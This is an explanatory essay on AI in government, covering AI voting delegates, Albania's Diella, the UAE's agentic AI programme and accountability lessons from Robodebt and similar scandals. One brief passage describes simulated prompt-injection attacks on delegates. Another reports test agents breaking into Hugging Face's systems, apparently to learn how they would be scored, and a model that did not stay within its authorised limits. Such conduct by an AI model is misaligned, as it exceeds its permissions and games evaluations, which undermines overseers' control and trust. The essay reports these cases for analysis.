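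Even those opinions go out of date, and so does consent. Someone who lets a delegate vote on bus timetables hasn't agreed that it may vote on pensions five years later. Permission could cover only named subjects and expire after a year unless the citizen reviewed the delegate's record and chose to renew. Elected representatives also have to seek voters' consent again, though less often. Expiry would limit the damage from a delegate's outdated memory, but the busy people who most need a delegate might well be the ones who forget to renew and lose theirs.

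The supplier of the underlying model gains influence too, because one software update could change millions of votes on the same day, whether or not anyone intended it. Gudiño and colleagues reply that manipulation is harder because many companies offer language models and people can switch between them. Switching is a good remedy when a supplier is caught cheating, but it works less well against errors that suppliers have in common. On Habermolt, agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, wrote opinions as similar to one another as those of the site's own agents. When Gudiño and colleagues made each prediction by majority vote among their six models, the results were no better than with a single model.

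Other people could also interfere by writing opinions designed to act as instructions to the model reading them. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* simulates such attacks, which aim to make the joint statement favour one side. Delegates read one another's opinions, which gives an attacker many places to try this. Citizens could also mislead their own delegates to get a better result. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) uses game theory to study what people would choose to reveal.

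A delegate that only gives advice avoids some of these problems, because its citizen still casts the vote. Atkinson and Saproza found that for a slim majority of the German voters they studied, Gemini recommended a party closer to their views on the three issues than the one they had chosen. The advice risked a worse match in just over 10% of cases. The gains were largest among people with little interest in politics or little formal education. Models often predict these people's views badly from demographic details, but advice can work better because it starts from opinions they have stated themselves.

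If millions of people took the same advice, its lean towards one party would still affect the election. But each person could ask for reasons, compare the advice with another source, or ignore it. Asking and comparing take time, so AI advisers would suit a few important votes a year better than the thousands of small decisions in a budget.

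## What has happened when an AI was given a place in government?

A few candidates have asked people to elect an AI, or at least a person who promised to follow one. In 2018 Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, on a promise to let AI shape its policies. He won 4,013 votes and came third of three candidates. In 2024 Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising to carry out a chatbot's decisions. He received 327 votes, about 3% of the total. In the same year Steve Endacott, a businessman, stood for the British Parliament in Brighton as "AI Steve", with a chatbot that discussed policy with residents. He got 179 votes.

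These results are weak evidence about whether people would accept AI in government, because most unknown independents do badly anyway. In all three cases a human would have held the office and could have ignored the software. But voters could at least reject these candidates. Albanians re-elected Edi Rama's government in May 2025, four months before he named an AI system as a minister, so they never voted on it.

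### Albania's AI minister

The system, Diella (Albanian for "sun"), started in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online portal, where it helped people find services and obtain documents. On 11 September 2025 Rama presented it as the member of his new cabinet in charge of public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) quotes his promise that tenders, the competitions for state contracts, would be "100 percent free from corruption".

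Corruption in procurement was a serious problem for Rama, because Albania wants to join the European Union by 2030 and the European Commission has repeatedly named it as an obstacle. Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția* reports his argument that Albania is a nation of cousins, where everyone knows someone, whereas technology has no friends and doesn't fear reprisals. This is a fair point about the officials who score bids, since they may well have relatives among the bidders, but so may the people who build the software and supply its data.

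The president's decree on the new government gave Rama direct responsibility for Diella. According to Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama's new cabinet and virtual minister*, this covered setting up and overseeing a virtual ministry, and the opposition called it unconstitutional. On 18 September parliament watched a recorded speech by Diella, shown as an animated woman in traditional dress. Members could not question the recording as they could have questioned a human nominee. Opposition members shouted and banged on their desks, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes, but parliament still approved the cabinet.

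ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026), a report from the news agency EFE, says that Diella's ministry has no building, staff or budget of its own. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and runs it. The government has never named a person who would be legally answerable for Diella's decisions.

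The decree doesn't settle that question, because overseeing a ministry is different from answering for each contract it awards. If Diella rejected the cheapest bid for a road, Rama would be politically responsible, but the decree doesn't specify whom the losing company could sue. Opposition politicians asked whether the police would arrest the programmer. The Democratic Party, the main opposition party, has taken the matter to the Constitutional Court.

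### What Diella has actually decided

There is no public evidence that Diella has ever awarded a contract or rejected a bid. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reported in February that Diella was still technically a chatbot. That month, the World Governments Summit in Dubai chose it from more than 1,500 entries for a government innovation award.

The procurement system is unfinished. NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Rama set 2027 as the completion date. Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike* quotes him in May as saying that experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications, the World Bank had approved them, and the government was ready to start building. In September, a year after the appointment, the head of the procurement agency told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was "still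 in development". The network's journalists concluded that Diella's role in tenders remained unclear.

In May Rama also said that the number of winning companies had risen relative to the number of tenders, which he took as a sign that more firms had access to public contracts. If the rise is real, it might be due to a reform he mentioned in the same speech, which moved tenders from the ministries to a central purchasing body. It can't be due to the AI system, because nobody had built it yet.

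Diella therefore has the title of a decision-maker, but for most of its existence it has done clerical work, which may still be useful. 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that the government played a video message in Diella's voice in November 2026. The message claimed over three million interactions since January 2025 and help with issuing more than 160,000 documents. That is about 19 interactions per document. The figures don't show how many people gave up, or how many would have obtained the same document from the ordinary website.

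The chatbot has recently started to act more like an agent. On 31 October 2026 Rama introduced a version that can complete 19 services from a spoken request, according to Tv Klan's *Kryeministri Rama*. The software finds the service, fills in the form and prepares the document. These services are a sensible place to begin because a citizen can usually see at once whether she has received the right certificate, whereas a company that loses a contract can't tell from the result whether the scoring was fair.

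Rama now makes more modest claims about Diella. According to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), he told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that no machine carries democratic legitimacy, and that a human institution and a named person must be answerable for every decision affecting the public. The president's decree names Rama as that person, but a prime minister can hardly examine every tender.

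On 17 November he announced a second AI system, "Gjoni", which will handle procurement tasks alongside Diella. He says in Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* that anyone with concerns will be able to check the process by hand, "contrary to what was said at the beginning". Allowing manual checks is probably the most important change since the appointment. The magazine Kosovo 2.0 had warned that independent experts couldn't find errors in Diella because they couldn't review its source code. Pages that bidders can read would meet part of this objection if they include the reasons for each score as well as the bids and the winner.

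### The investigation and the lawsuit

AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, is under criminal investigation. In December 2025 a special anti-corruption court ordered measures including house arrest against senior officials there. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarises reporting on the case by investigative journalists at the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. Prosecutors accuse the officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They have charged the agency's director, its deputy director and two technology company owners, and the authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets.

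As of August 2026, prosecutors had not indicted any of them, and the case was still open. The tenders at issue did not include Diella's development, and EFE found no sign that anyone had used Diella's platform for wrongdoing. The case is therefore not evidence that the software is corrupt or failed to work as intended.

It does cast doubt on the promise about tenders. Prosecutors suspect that in 2025 the group had a technology entrepreneur kidnapped and threatened with death to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. An AI that scored every bid perfectly would not have prevented this, because the alleged crime did not involve the scoring. Officials can also write a contract's requirements so that only one company meets them, and a fair scoring system will then pick that company. Erjon Curraj, an expert on digital government whom 24 Ore's *OCCRP* quotes, thinks the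 main question is who controls the data and who guarantees its integrity. Software could remove an official's discretion over scores, but corrupt officials could then exploit the stages before and after the scoring.

In a separate dispute, the actor Anila Bisha is suing the government, AKSHI, Rama and the private company involved in producing the avatar for €1 million in damages over the use of her face for Diella. She signed a contract in December 2024 that, by her account, allowed the use of her image and voice for one year, for the chatbot on e-Albania. She learned of Diella's new role while watching the presentation of the cabinet. Strangers now call her "Minister Diella", and she says she has suffered harassment. The government denies wrongdoing. According to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, a court in Tirana refused in early 2026 to suspend Diella immediately but allowed the main case to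 continue.

Bisha's complaint is about consent, and it resembles the problem with AI delegates that go on to vote on new subjects. She agreed to be the face of a help desk, and the government later gave it a seat in the cabinet. Similarly, citizens' willingness to let the chatbot find their documents doesn't show that they would let it decide who builds their roads.

### The United Arab Emirates

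The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has a much larger programme. The country is a federation of seven hereditary monarchies, not an electoral democracy. Its rulers choose the president, and the partly elected Federal National Council has mainly advisory powers. The UAE can therefore help show whether AI can do a government's work on a large scale, but not whether citizens would keep a real say.

In June 2025 the UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the Cabinet in January 2026. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* reports that it would also advise the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. It would analyse their decisions immediately and offer technical advice, but he did not say it would have a vote.

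In September 2026 the Cabinet launched the Cabinet AI Advisor, which seems to put this idea into practice. When a minister brings a proposal, the system's 32 specialised AI assistants estimate its financial, economic, social and environmental effects, and compare it with national priorities and with practice in other countries. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) reports that the system also connects each proposal to relevant past Cabinet decisions. It then recommends a course of action, and later monitors how officials carry out the Cabinet's decision.

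The ministers still decide, but the system could influence them a great deal. *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, sets out three messages* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, reports that the recommendations draw on "an approved set of inputs and sources". Whoever approves those sources can steer the advice without changing the software. If the set included reports on how much a new motorway would help trade but none on how many households it would displace, the 32 assistants could mislead the Cabinet even if they all worked perfectly.

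At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved a system for issuing its decisions with the support of AI agents, to keep work going and speed up decision-making. The announcement doesn't specify what the agents would do. Formatting a decision that ministers have already made would be clerical work, but an agent that could issue a routine decision when no minister objected in time would be close to a final decision-maker.

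### Half of government

In April 2026 the UAE set a more ambitious target of moving 50% of federal sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a deputy prime minister, oversees the programme, and the minister of cabinet affairs, Mohammad Al Gergawi, leads the task force that runs it.

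The first four agents appeared in May. According to The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026), they work on procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support. Most seem to help staff more than replace them. The customer service agent, for example, finds information for an employee, who then answers the customer. Al Gergawi said that month that his ministry was using about 140 AI assistants.

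The work since then has mostly been preparation. WAM's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026) describes the first phase, which ended by September, as training staff, surveying services and setting priorities. Ministries had proposed projects to start in the next phase. The Cabinet approved a full strategy on 25 November, seven months into the two-year period.

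On the same day, it approved FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies can build and run agents. They can access AI models through a single secure gateway and reuse one another's software. The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) reports that 17 companies and other organisations joined as partners two days later. A public assistant called Mira, due in March 2027, will let people ask for any connected service in their own language.

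A shared platform makes it much cheaper to extend a working agent to another ministry, which is one of the conditions for the scaling claim to hold. But a single bad update could then affect every ministry at once, as it could with AI delegates that rely on one supplier.

### How the half is counted

The target is less precise than it sounds, because its meaning depends on what officials count. In April the aim was autonomous decision-making. In November, WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) described it as a move to "models supported by Agentic AI" across half of operations, services and procedures.

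Suppose a ministry uses an AI agent to process fishing licences. The agent could read each application, decide and issue the licence itself, or it could summarise the application for an officer, who decides. The April wording fits only the first arrangement, but the November wording could cover both. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of a finance company, said 50% was achievable if it meant services with some help from AI. He thought problems of trust and accountability would still limit fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

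The share of a ministry's work that has been converted also depends on whether services or requests are counted. A ministry might have ten services, one of which receives 90% of all requests while the other nine share the rest equally. Converting five of the small ones would reach 50% of its services but less than 6% of its requests. Converting only the big one would reach 10% of its services and 90% of its requests. WAM (2026) reports separate 50% targets for public services and for internal operations such as finance and human resources, which helps a little, but neither target has a published rule for counting.

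The people doing the counting also have a stake in the result, because the government assesses ministers on how quickly they adopt the technology. Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* explains that a team in each federal body, headed by its minister or chief, sets targets and chooses the indicators for judging the body's transformation. A minister would therefore look better by counting generously. Some bodies have already promised more than half, including the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court, which are each aiming for 75%, according to Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*.

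The goals for quality are even harder to interpret. The November strategy aims to at least halve the time government operations take and to improve the quality and accuracy of outputs by 90%. If 95% of a ministry's decisions are already correct, their accuracy can't rise by 90%. The target might mean removing nine errors in ten, which would make 99.5% of decisions correct. Without a published definition and a starting figure, nobody outside the government could tell whether a ministry had succeeded.

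No independent evaluation of the programme appears to exist. In September the government reported 308 million digital transactions over the past year and 92% satisfaction with its priority services. These figures mostly cover the period before it introduced the agents, so they are useful mainly as a baseline. They also suggest that the government already ran large digital services competently, which is an advantage for the programme. A fair test would be to convert some services before others and compare their errors, delays and complaints. The phased rollout would make this fairly easy if the government published the results.

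### The two cases side by side

| | Diella in Albania | The UAE programme |
|---|---|---|
| Announced role | Minister in charge of public procurement | Advisory member of the Cabinet, plus agents across half of federal government |
| Legal power | A ministerial title, but no known power to award contracts | Advice only in the Cabinet; no detailed public account of what agents may decide |
| Responsible human | The prime minister by decree, but nobody named for individual decisions | Ministers and heads of federal bodies, under Sheikh Mansour |
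| Citizen input | None on the appointment; citizens use the chatbot | None announced on the programme's aims; citizens use the services |
| Route of appeal | A promise that people can check tenders by hand | No special route announced |
| Measured result | The government's own usage figures, and nothing on corruption | The government's own figures, and no independent evaluation |

Albania's record looks worse than the UAE's partly because more people have been free to examine it. Prosecutors investigated the agency, opposition parties went to court, an actor sued the prime minister, and journalists asked the procurement agency what Diella did. Most of what is known about the UAE's programme comes from officials' announcements, published by state media or repeated in newspapers. The lack of reported failures there is therefore weak evidence that the agents work well.

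Neither case tests hybrid government with real citizen participation. Albania has elections but isn't known to have given its AI any power over contracts. The UAE plans to give AI agents a great deal of work, but its citizens can't vote out their government.

### How reliable are AI agents in 2026?

Both governments' plans depend on agents that can carry out a long series of steps correctly. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures this ability by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimating how long a task can be before an AI fails half the time. It calls this length the AI's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) estimates a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

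A tax office couldn't use an agent that failed half the time, and an agent's horizon is much shorter if it has to succeed more often. METR first estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success but 27 minutes for 80%. The UK's AI Security Institute has since estimated that the 80% horizon doubles about every four months. If that trend held, the best agents at the end of 2026 would complete three- or four-hour tasks 80% of the time.

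Even an 80% success rate is far too low for most government work unless a person checks the results. Agents should do better on most government transactions, which are much simpler than METR's tasks, but a low error rate would still produce many errors across a country. If agents handled half of the UAE's 308 million yearly transactions and got 1% of them wrong, they would make about 1.5 million errors a year, or more than 4,000 a day. At 0.1%, they would make over 150,000 a year. Human staff make errors too, so the useful comparison is with their current error rate, which neither government has published.

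Errors also accumulate within a single case. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and doesn't notice and fix its mistakes, it will complete ten steps correctly in about 90% of cases, but a hundred steps in only about 37%. Renewing a licence may take ten steps, while evaluating the bids for a hospital could easily take hundreds.

AI agents sometimes complete a task by doing things that nobody authorised. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and concluded that the agents had mainly been looking for information about how the test would score them. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a newer model because in internal tests it didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits.

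The Hugging Face agents were working on hacking problems, and nobody knows how often an agent that processes tax returns would do anything similar. But a government agent could cause harm without breaking into anything, because the government gives it access to tax records, payments and contracts. Manish Ranjan, a technology analyst, told Computer Weekly that governments should decide in advance which decisions an agent may take alone, which a person must review, and which must stay with people. Limits on access would help enforce those rules. For example, a procurement agent might be able to read bids but not alter them, sign a contract or send a payment. It could still recommend the wrong company, but a person would have to act on the mistake before any money moved.

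## Who answers when an automated decision is wrong across a whole country?

An official who signs a contract may catch a procurement agent's mistake, but a system that assesses benefits or taxes can repeat the same mistake in every similar case before anyone notices. The people it harms need their cases corrected, and they need someone who has to explain what happened and face the consequences.

### Which parts of accountability an AI can meet

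Bovens defines accountability in four parts: explaining, being questioned, being judged and facing consequences. Suppose an automated system cuts a woman's housing benefit by $40 a week, and she takes the case to a tribunal.

Software can provide much of the explanation for a decision by listing the facts it used and the rule it applied, within seconds and in the recipient's own language. This list is reliable when the system follows written rules, but a language model can write a convincing explanation that doesn't match how it reached the result. The ministry would therefore also have to keep a record made at the time of the decision. Neither the model nor the record can show why the government chose to cut benefits in such cases.

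Software may even answer questions better than an official, because it can rerun her case with different facts and show whether she would keep the $40 if her brother moved out. But the tribunal might also ask who tested the system, what the ministry's lawyers advised, and why nobody acted on earlier complaints, and only people can give evidence about those things.

A tribunal can find the cut unlawful without knowing who or what made it. But judging conduct requires someone who had a duty and could have acted otherwise. Imposing consequences also requires a person or an institution. A court can cancel the decision and a parliament can switch the system off, but only a body with money can pay compensation, and switching off software won't deter the next minister from buying a bad system. It therefore matters that Albania has named nobody who is legally answerable for Diella's decisions.

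### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments from people, many of whom had been fully entitled to them. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to summon witnesses, reported on it in 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the Commission's overview, the main source for what follows. All sums are in Australian dollars.

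The law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office held employers' figures for longer periods, often a whole year. For some years the Department of Human Services had compared these figures with what people had declared. Each year staff picked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files. They contacted the person concerned in each case, and asked the employer for details if the difference remained unexplained.

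Robodebt removed most of that work. Software found the differences, and the department wrote to the person, asking them to explain online. If they didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference, or agreed with the employer's total, the system divided the total evenly among the fortnights in the period. It raised a debt for each fortnight in which this average was too high for the benefit paid, and could add a 10% penalty. People had to find payslips up to five years old, although the department's website had advised them to keep payslips for six months. The department deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to force people to respond online.

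### How averaging created false debts

Suppose a warehouse worker earns $13,000 between July and December, loses her job, and claims a benefit from January to June. Australia's tax year starts in July, so both periods fall in the same tax year, which has 26 fortnights.

| | 13 fortnights at work | 13 fortnights on benefit | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she earned each fortnight | $1,000 | $0 | $13,000 |
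| What averaging shows each fortnight | $500 | $500 | $13,000 |

If the benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150 a fortnight, the system would calculate that she had been overpaid $175 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefit. It would bill her for $2,275, or $2,502.50 with the penalty, when she owed nothing. If the letter asked her to confirm that she had earned $13,000 that year, she would incur the debt by truthfully saying yes.

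Income averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation whose author wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, explains that averaging was especially unsuitable for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

### The numbers and the money

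When the government launched the full system in September 2016, it began sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as staff had previously reviewed in a year. By late January 2017 the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those it had dealt with. Pilots in 2015 had already shown that only about 40% of people made contact. Many who didn't reply had moved house or no longer checked their government inbox.

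The government eventually refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. *Accountability and justice*, an early call for the Royal Commission, put the number of people with such debts at about 433,000. Some of them had probably received too much benefit, but nobody knows how many, because averaging couldn't establish what anyone owed.

The government expected the wider package of welfare measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. According to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), the scheme has cost the government more than $2.4 billion. That figure doesn't include the harm to people who went without food to repay debts they didn't owe, or to the families of those who took their own lives.

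### Who knew

Officials had reason to doubt that averaging was legal before the scheme began, and they received several further warnings.

| When | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not fit the law | The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 didn't mention averaging and claimed that assessments wouldn't change |
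| December 2016 | The national council of welfare charities described the false debts to the minister | Ministers defended the scheme and attacked its critics |
| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked about its legality | Officials gave him an untrue explanation, and his report concluded that the debts were accurate |
| While the scheme ran | Tribunal members ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt | The department put those cases right and otherwise ignored the rulings |
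| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice found averaging unlawful | The Department of Social Services never had the advice finalised |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser to the government, agreed | The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November |

Two people took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, the department recalculated the debt as zero, which avoided a ruling on whether averaging was legal. It settled the second case in November, and the court declared that averaged income couldn't establish a debt. The tribunal had already reached the same conclusion, but its first-level rulings were not public, so the department could lose one case without other people learning that they might win theirs.

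Many people had the chance to stop Robodebt, and nothing in the software was hidden from them. The scheme's central rule can be stated in one sentence, and the government's own lawyers had questioned that rule. The checks failed because officials withheld information from the oversight bodies.

### Who faced the consequences

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, published in March 2026, found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services in 2015 while officials prepared the proposal for Cabinet, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC referred neither for prosecution, because key admissions to its own investigators can't be used in a criminal trial.

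The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister who had approved the plan's development and who later became prime minister. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the NACC blamed departments' shortcomings for his failure to realise that their advice was misleading. Morrison's *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (March 2026) said the result rejected the Royal Commission's key findings about him. The two inquiries disagreed about who was to blame even though every official could be identified. Responsibility would be even harder to settle if some of the misleading advice had come from an AI.

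Compensation has also been slow. The victims' first settlement paid out about $112 million in 2022. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another $475 million, an average of $3,800 for each of about 125,000 registered claimants. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that people who want an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028, almost twelve years after the full launch.

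### The Dutch benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefits fraud and often demanded that they repay years of benefits. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes software that scored applications for risk and counted not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor. Officials then reviewed the high-scoring applications, but the system gave no reasons for the scores.

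The Dutch software selected people to investigate, whereas Robodebt calculated the debts. Dutch tax officials demanded full repayment over errors as small as a missing signature. The courts' role also differed from the Robodebt case, because the highest Dutch administrative court accepted this strict reading of the law until 2019, which left parents with little to gain from an appeal.

The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, when an election was already due in March. The resignation was a more visible consequence than any Australian minister faced, but the prime minister's party won the election and he stayed in office.

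The Dutch system learned from past cases, while Robodebt followed fixed rules. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission calling Robodebt "extremely rigid". Neither system resembled today's language models. A modern AI might have read a claimant's explanation, noticed that her pay stopped in December, and cancelled the debt. But reading the explanation would not have helped if the ministry had told the AI to treat averages as proof.

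A modern system could also make an unlawful rule harder to find. Robodebt's rule was written down, so a lawyer could compare it with the Social Security Act. If a language model had learned from thousands of old decisions to treat irregular earnings as suspicious, the rule might not be written anywhere, and a lawyer would have to infer it from the results.

### Why scale matters

A 1% error rate means 50 wrong decisions in a town that makes 5,000, and a small office could correct those by hand. In a country that makes ten million decisions, it means 100,000 wrong ones. A tribunal that could hear 10,000 extra cases a year would need ten years to hear them all.

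Most people never appeal. If an error took money from 100,000 people and one in twenty appealed and won, the other 95,000 would not get their money back. Something similar happened under Robodebt, when the department corrected the cases it lost but kept using income averaging for everyone else.

Human officials also make mistakes, but different officials make different ones. One may be too harsh on students and another on carers, so the mistakes are spread across many groups. When software makes the decisions, every error can have the same cause and affect the same kind of person. A system that is right for 99% of the population could still be wrong for every casual worker who lost a job in December.

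A shared cause does make errors easier to correct. Once officials admit that a rule is wrong, they can search the records for everyone it affected, which they could not do for separate mistakes by a thousand officials. The Australian government announced mass refunds about six months after it stopped relying on averaging. Getting it to stop was harder and took almost three years from the first wave of public complaints.

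### Can a human approve each decision?

The usual remedy is to have a person approve each decision. Spending ten minutes on each of Robodebt's 20,000 weekly notices would have taken about 90 full-time staff. At one minute each, it would have taken nine, but a minute isn't long enough to call an employer. A checker who saw only that a claimant had declared $0 and the system showed $500 might well have approved the debt.

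Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviewed research on human oversight and found that the vast majority of it suggests people can't reliably protect others from an algorithm's errors, biases or inflexibility. Green argues that requiring human approval can even do harm by making officials feel safe adopting a bad system and reducing the accountability of those who sold or chose it.

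Later experiments support this. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested 1,400 banking and recruitment professionals in Italy and Germany and found that they were as likely to follow advice from an AI that discriminated as from a fair one. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 528 people chose job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. When the AI favoured candidates of one race, people followed it up to 90% of the time. Neither experiment involved welfare officials, who may know their cases better but would probably have less time for each one.

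The approver may also be blamed. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares people in this position to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. When an automated system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame despite having had little control over the system, while its makers and managers avoid it. For example, a benefits officer who clicked "approve" on 500 false debts in a day would be easy to discipline.

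### An algorithm that assessors can't overrule

Since November 2025, Australia has used an algorithm to set home care funding for older people. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool, which assigns one of eight levels of support, worth from about $10,700 to $78,100 a year. Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening* explains that the government, against expert advice, removed assessors' power to change the result because it wanted consistent decisions. Being placed one level too low can cost a person between $5,300 and $20,000 a year.

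The tool combines 11 separate tests. If each were independently wrong 5% of the time, 43% of people would have an error in at least one. Many of these errors wouldn't change the level, but an assessor who notices one that does still can't correct the result. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that some people asked for a new assessment because their health had got worse, and the tool put them on a lower level. By July 2026, people had made 834 requests for internal review, though we can't tell from that number alone how often the tool is wrong.

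In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman said the government had introduced the system unreasonably and recommended letting assessors overrule it. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes his view that the department may still not understand key parts of the legal framework it created. The Senate had already passed a bill with a similar aim, but the lower house had not passed it by July. The government has promised an independent review for the first half of 2027 and expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January.

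Giving assessors this power may still be useful, even though Green found that people are bad at checking algorithms, because assessors have met the person. An assessor who has watched a man struggle to get out of his chair knows something that the scores may not capture. An official who sees only the algorithm's output has nothing to compare it with. Assessors have biases too, so the department should record their changes and check whether people get better care as a result.

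A similar question has come up in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disabled Australians' support. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that in 2023 the minister in charge rejected comparisons with Robodebt because staff could alter the plans that the scheme's software helped to produce. In December 2025 the scheme's agency promised that trained staff would always approve plans. Dubbo Photo News' *Dubbo mum petitions parliament as AI decision-making looms in NDIS* reports that the Guardian had just seen an internal briefing suggesting that staff wouldn't be able to amend them. The promise and the briefing could both be accurate, since an official can be required to approve a plan without being allowed to change it.

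### What the law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. A government can therefore pass a law allowing automated decisions, such as those about benefits, provided the law includes suitable safeguards for the people affected.

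The word "solely" seemed to leave a large gap, because an agency could avoid the rule by adding a person who approved everything. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed that gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman had been refused a loan after SCHUFA gave her a low score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender decided. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a ministry's fraud score might count as a decision if officials nearly always follow it, though the case concerned a private company.

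The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the systems themselves, and classifies AI that assesses eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, overrule it and stop it, and public bodies must assess its effects on fundamental rights before using it. Affected people can ask for an explanation of the AI's role in a decision. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), in The National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

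The AI Act probably wouldn't have covered Robodebt, because it isn't meant to apply to software that only carries out rules written by people. Article 22 and Australia's new privacy rules don't have this limit. The Australian rules, which start on 10 December 2026, cover simple rule-based programs as well as AI. They require organisations to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of decisions their software makes or helps to make, according to Carroll & O'Dea's *Is Software Helping Make Decisions About Your Customers Or Staff?* (2026). A claimant could learn from the policy that a computer was involved, but not why she received a bill.

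Australia still has no general law on automated government decisions. The Royal Commission recommended considering one in 2023, and public consultation ended in January 2025. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision making by government* reports that 46 provisions already authorise automated decisions, with very uneven safeguards. In September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill that would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review. Her *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) acknowledges that the government is developing its own rules and so is unlikely to support the bill.

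### May officials delegate public power to software?

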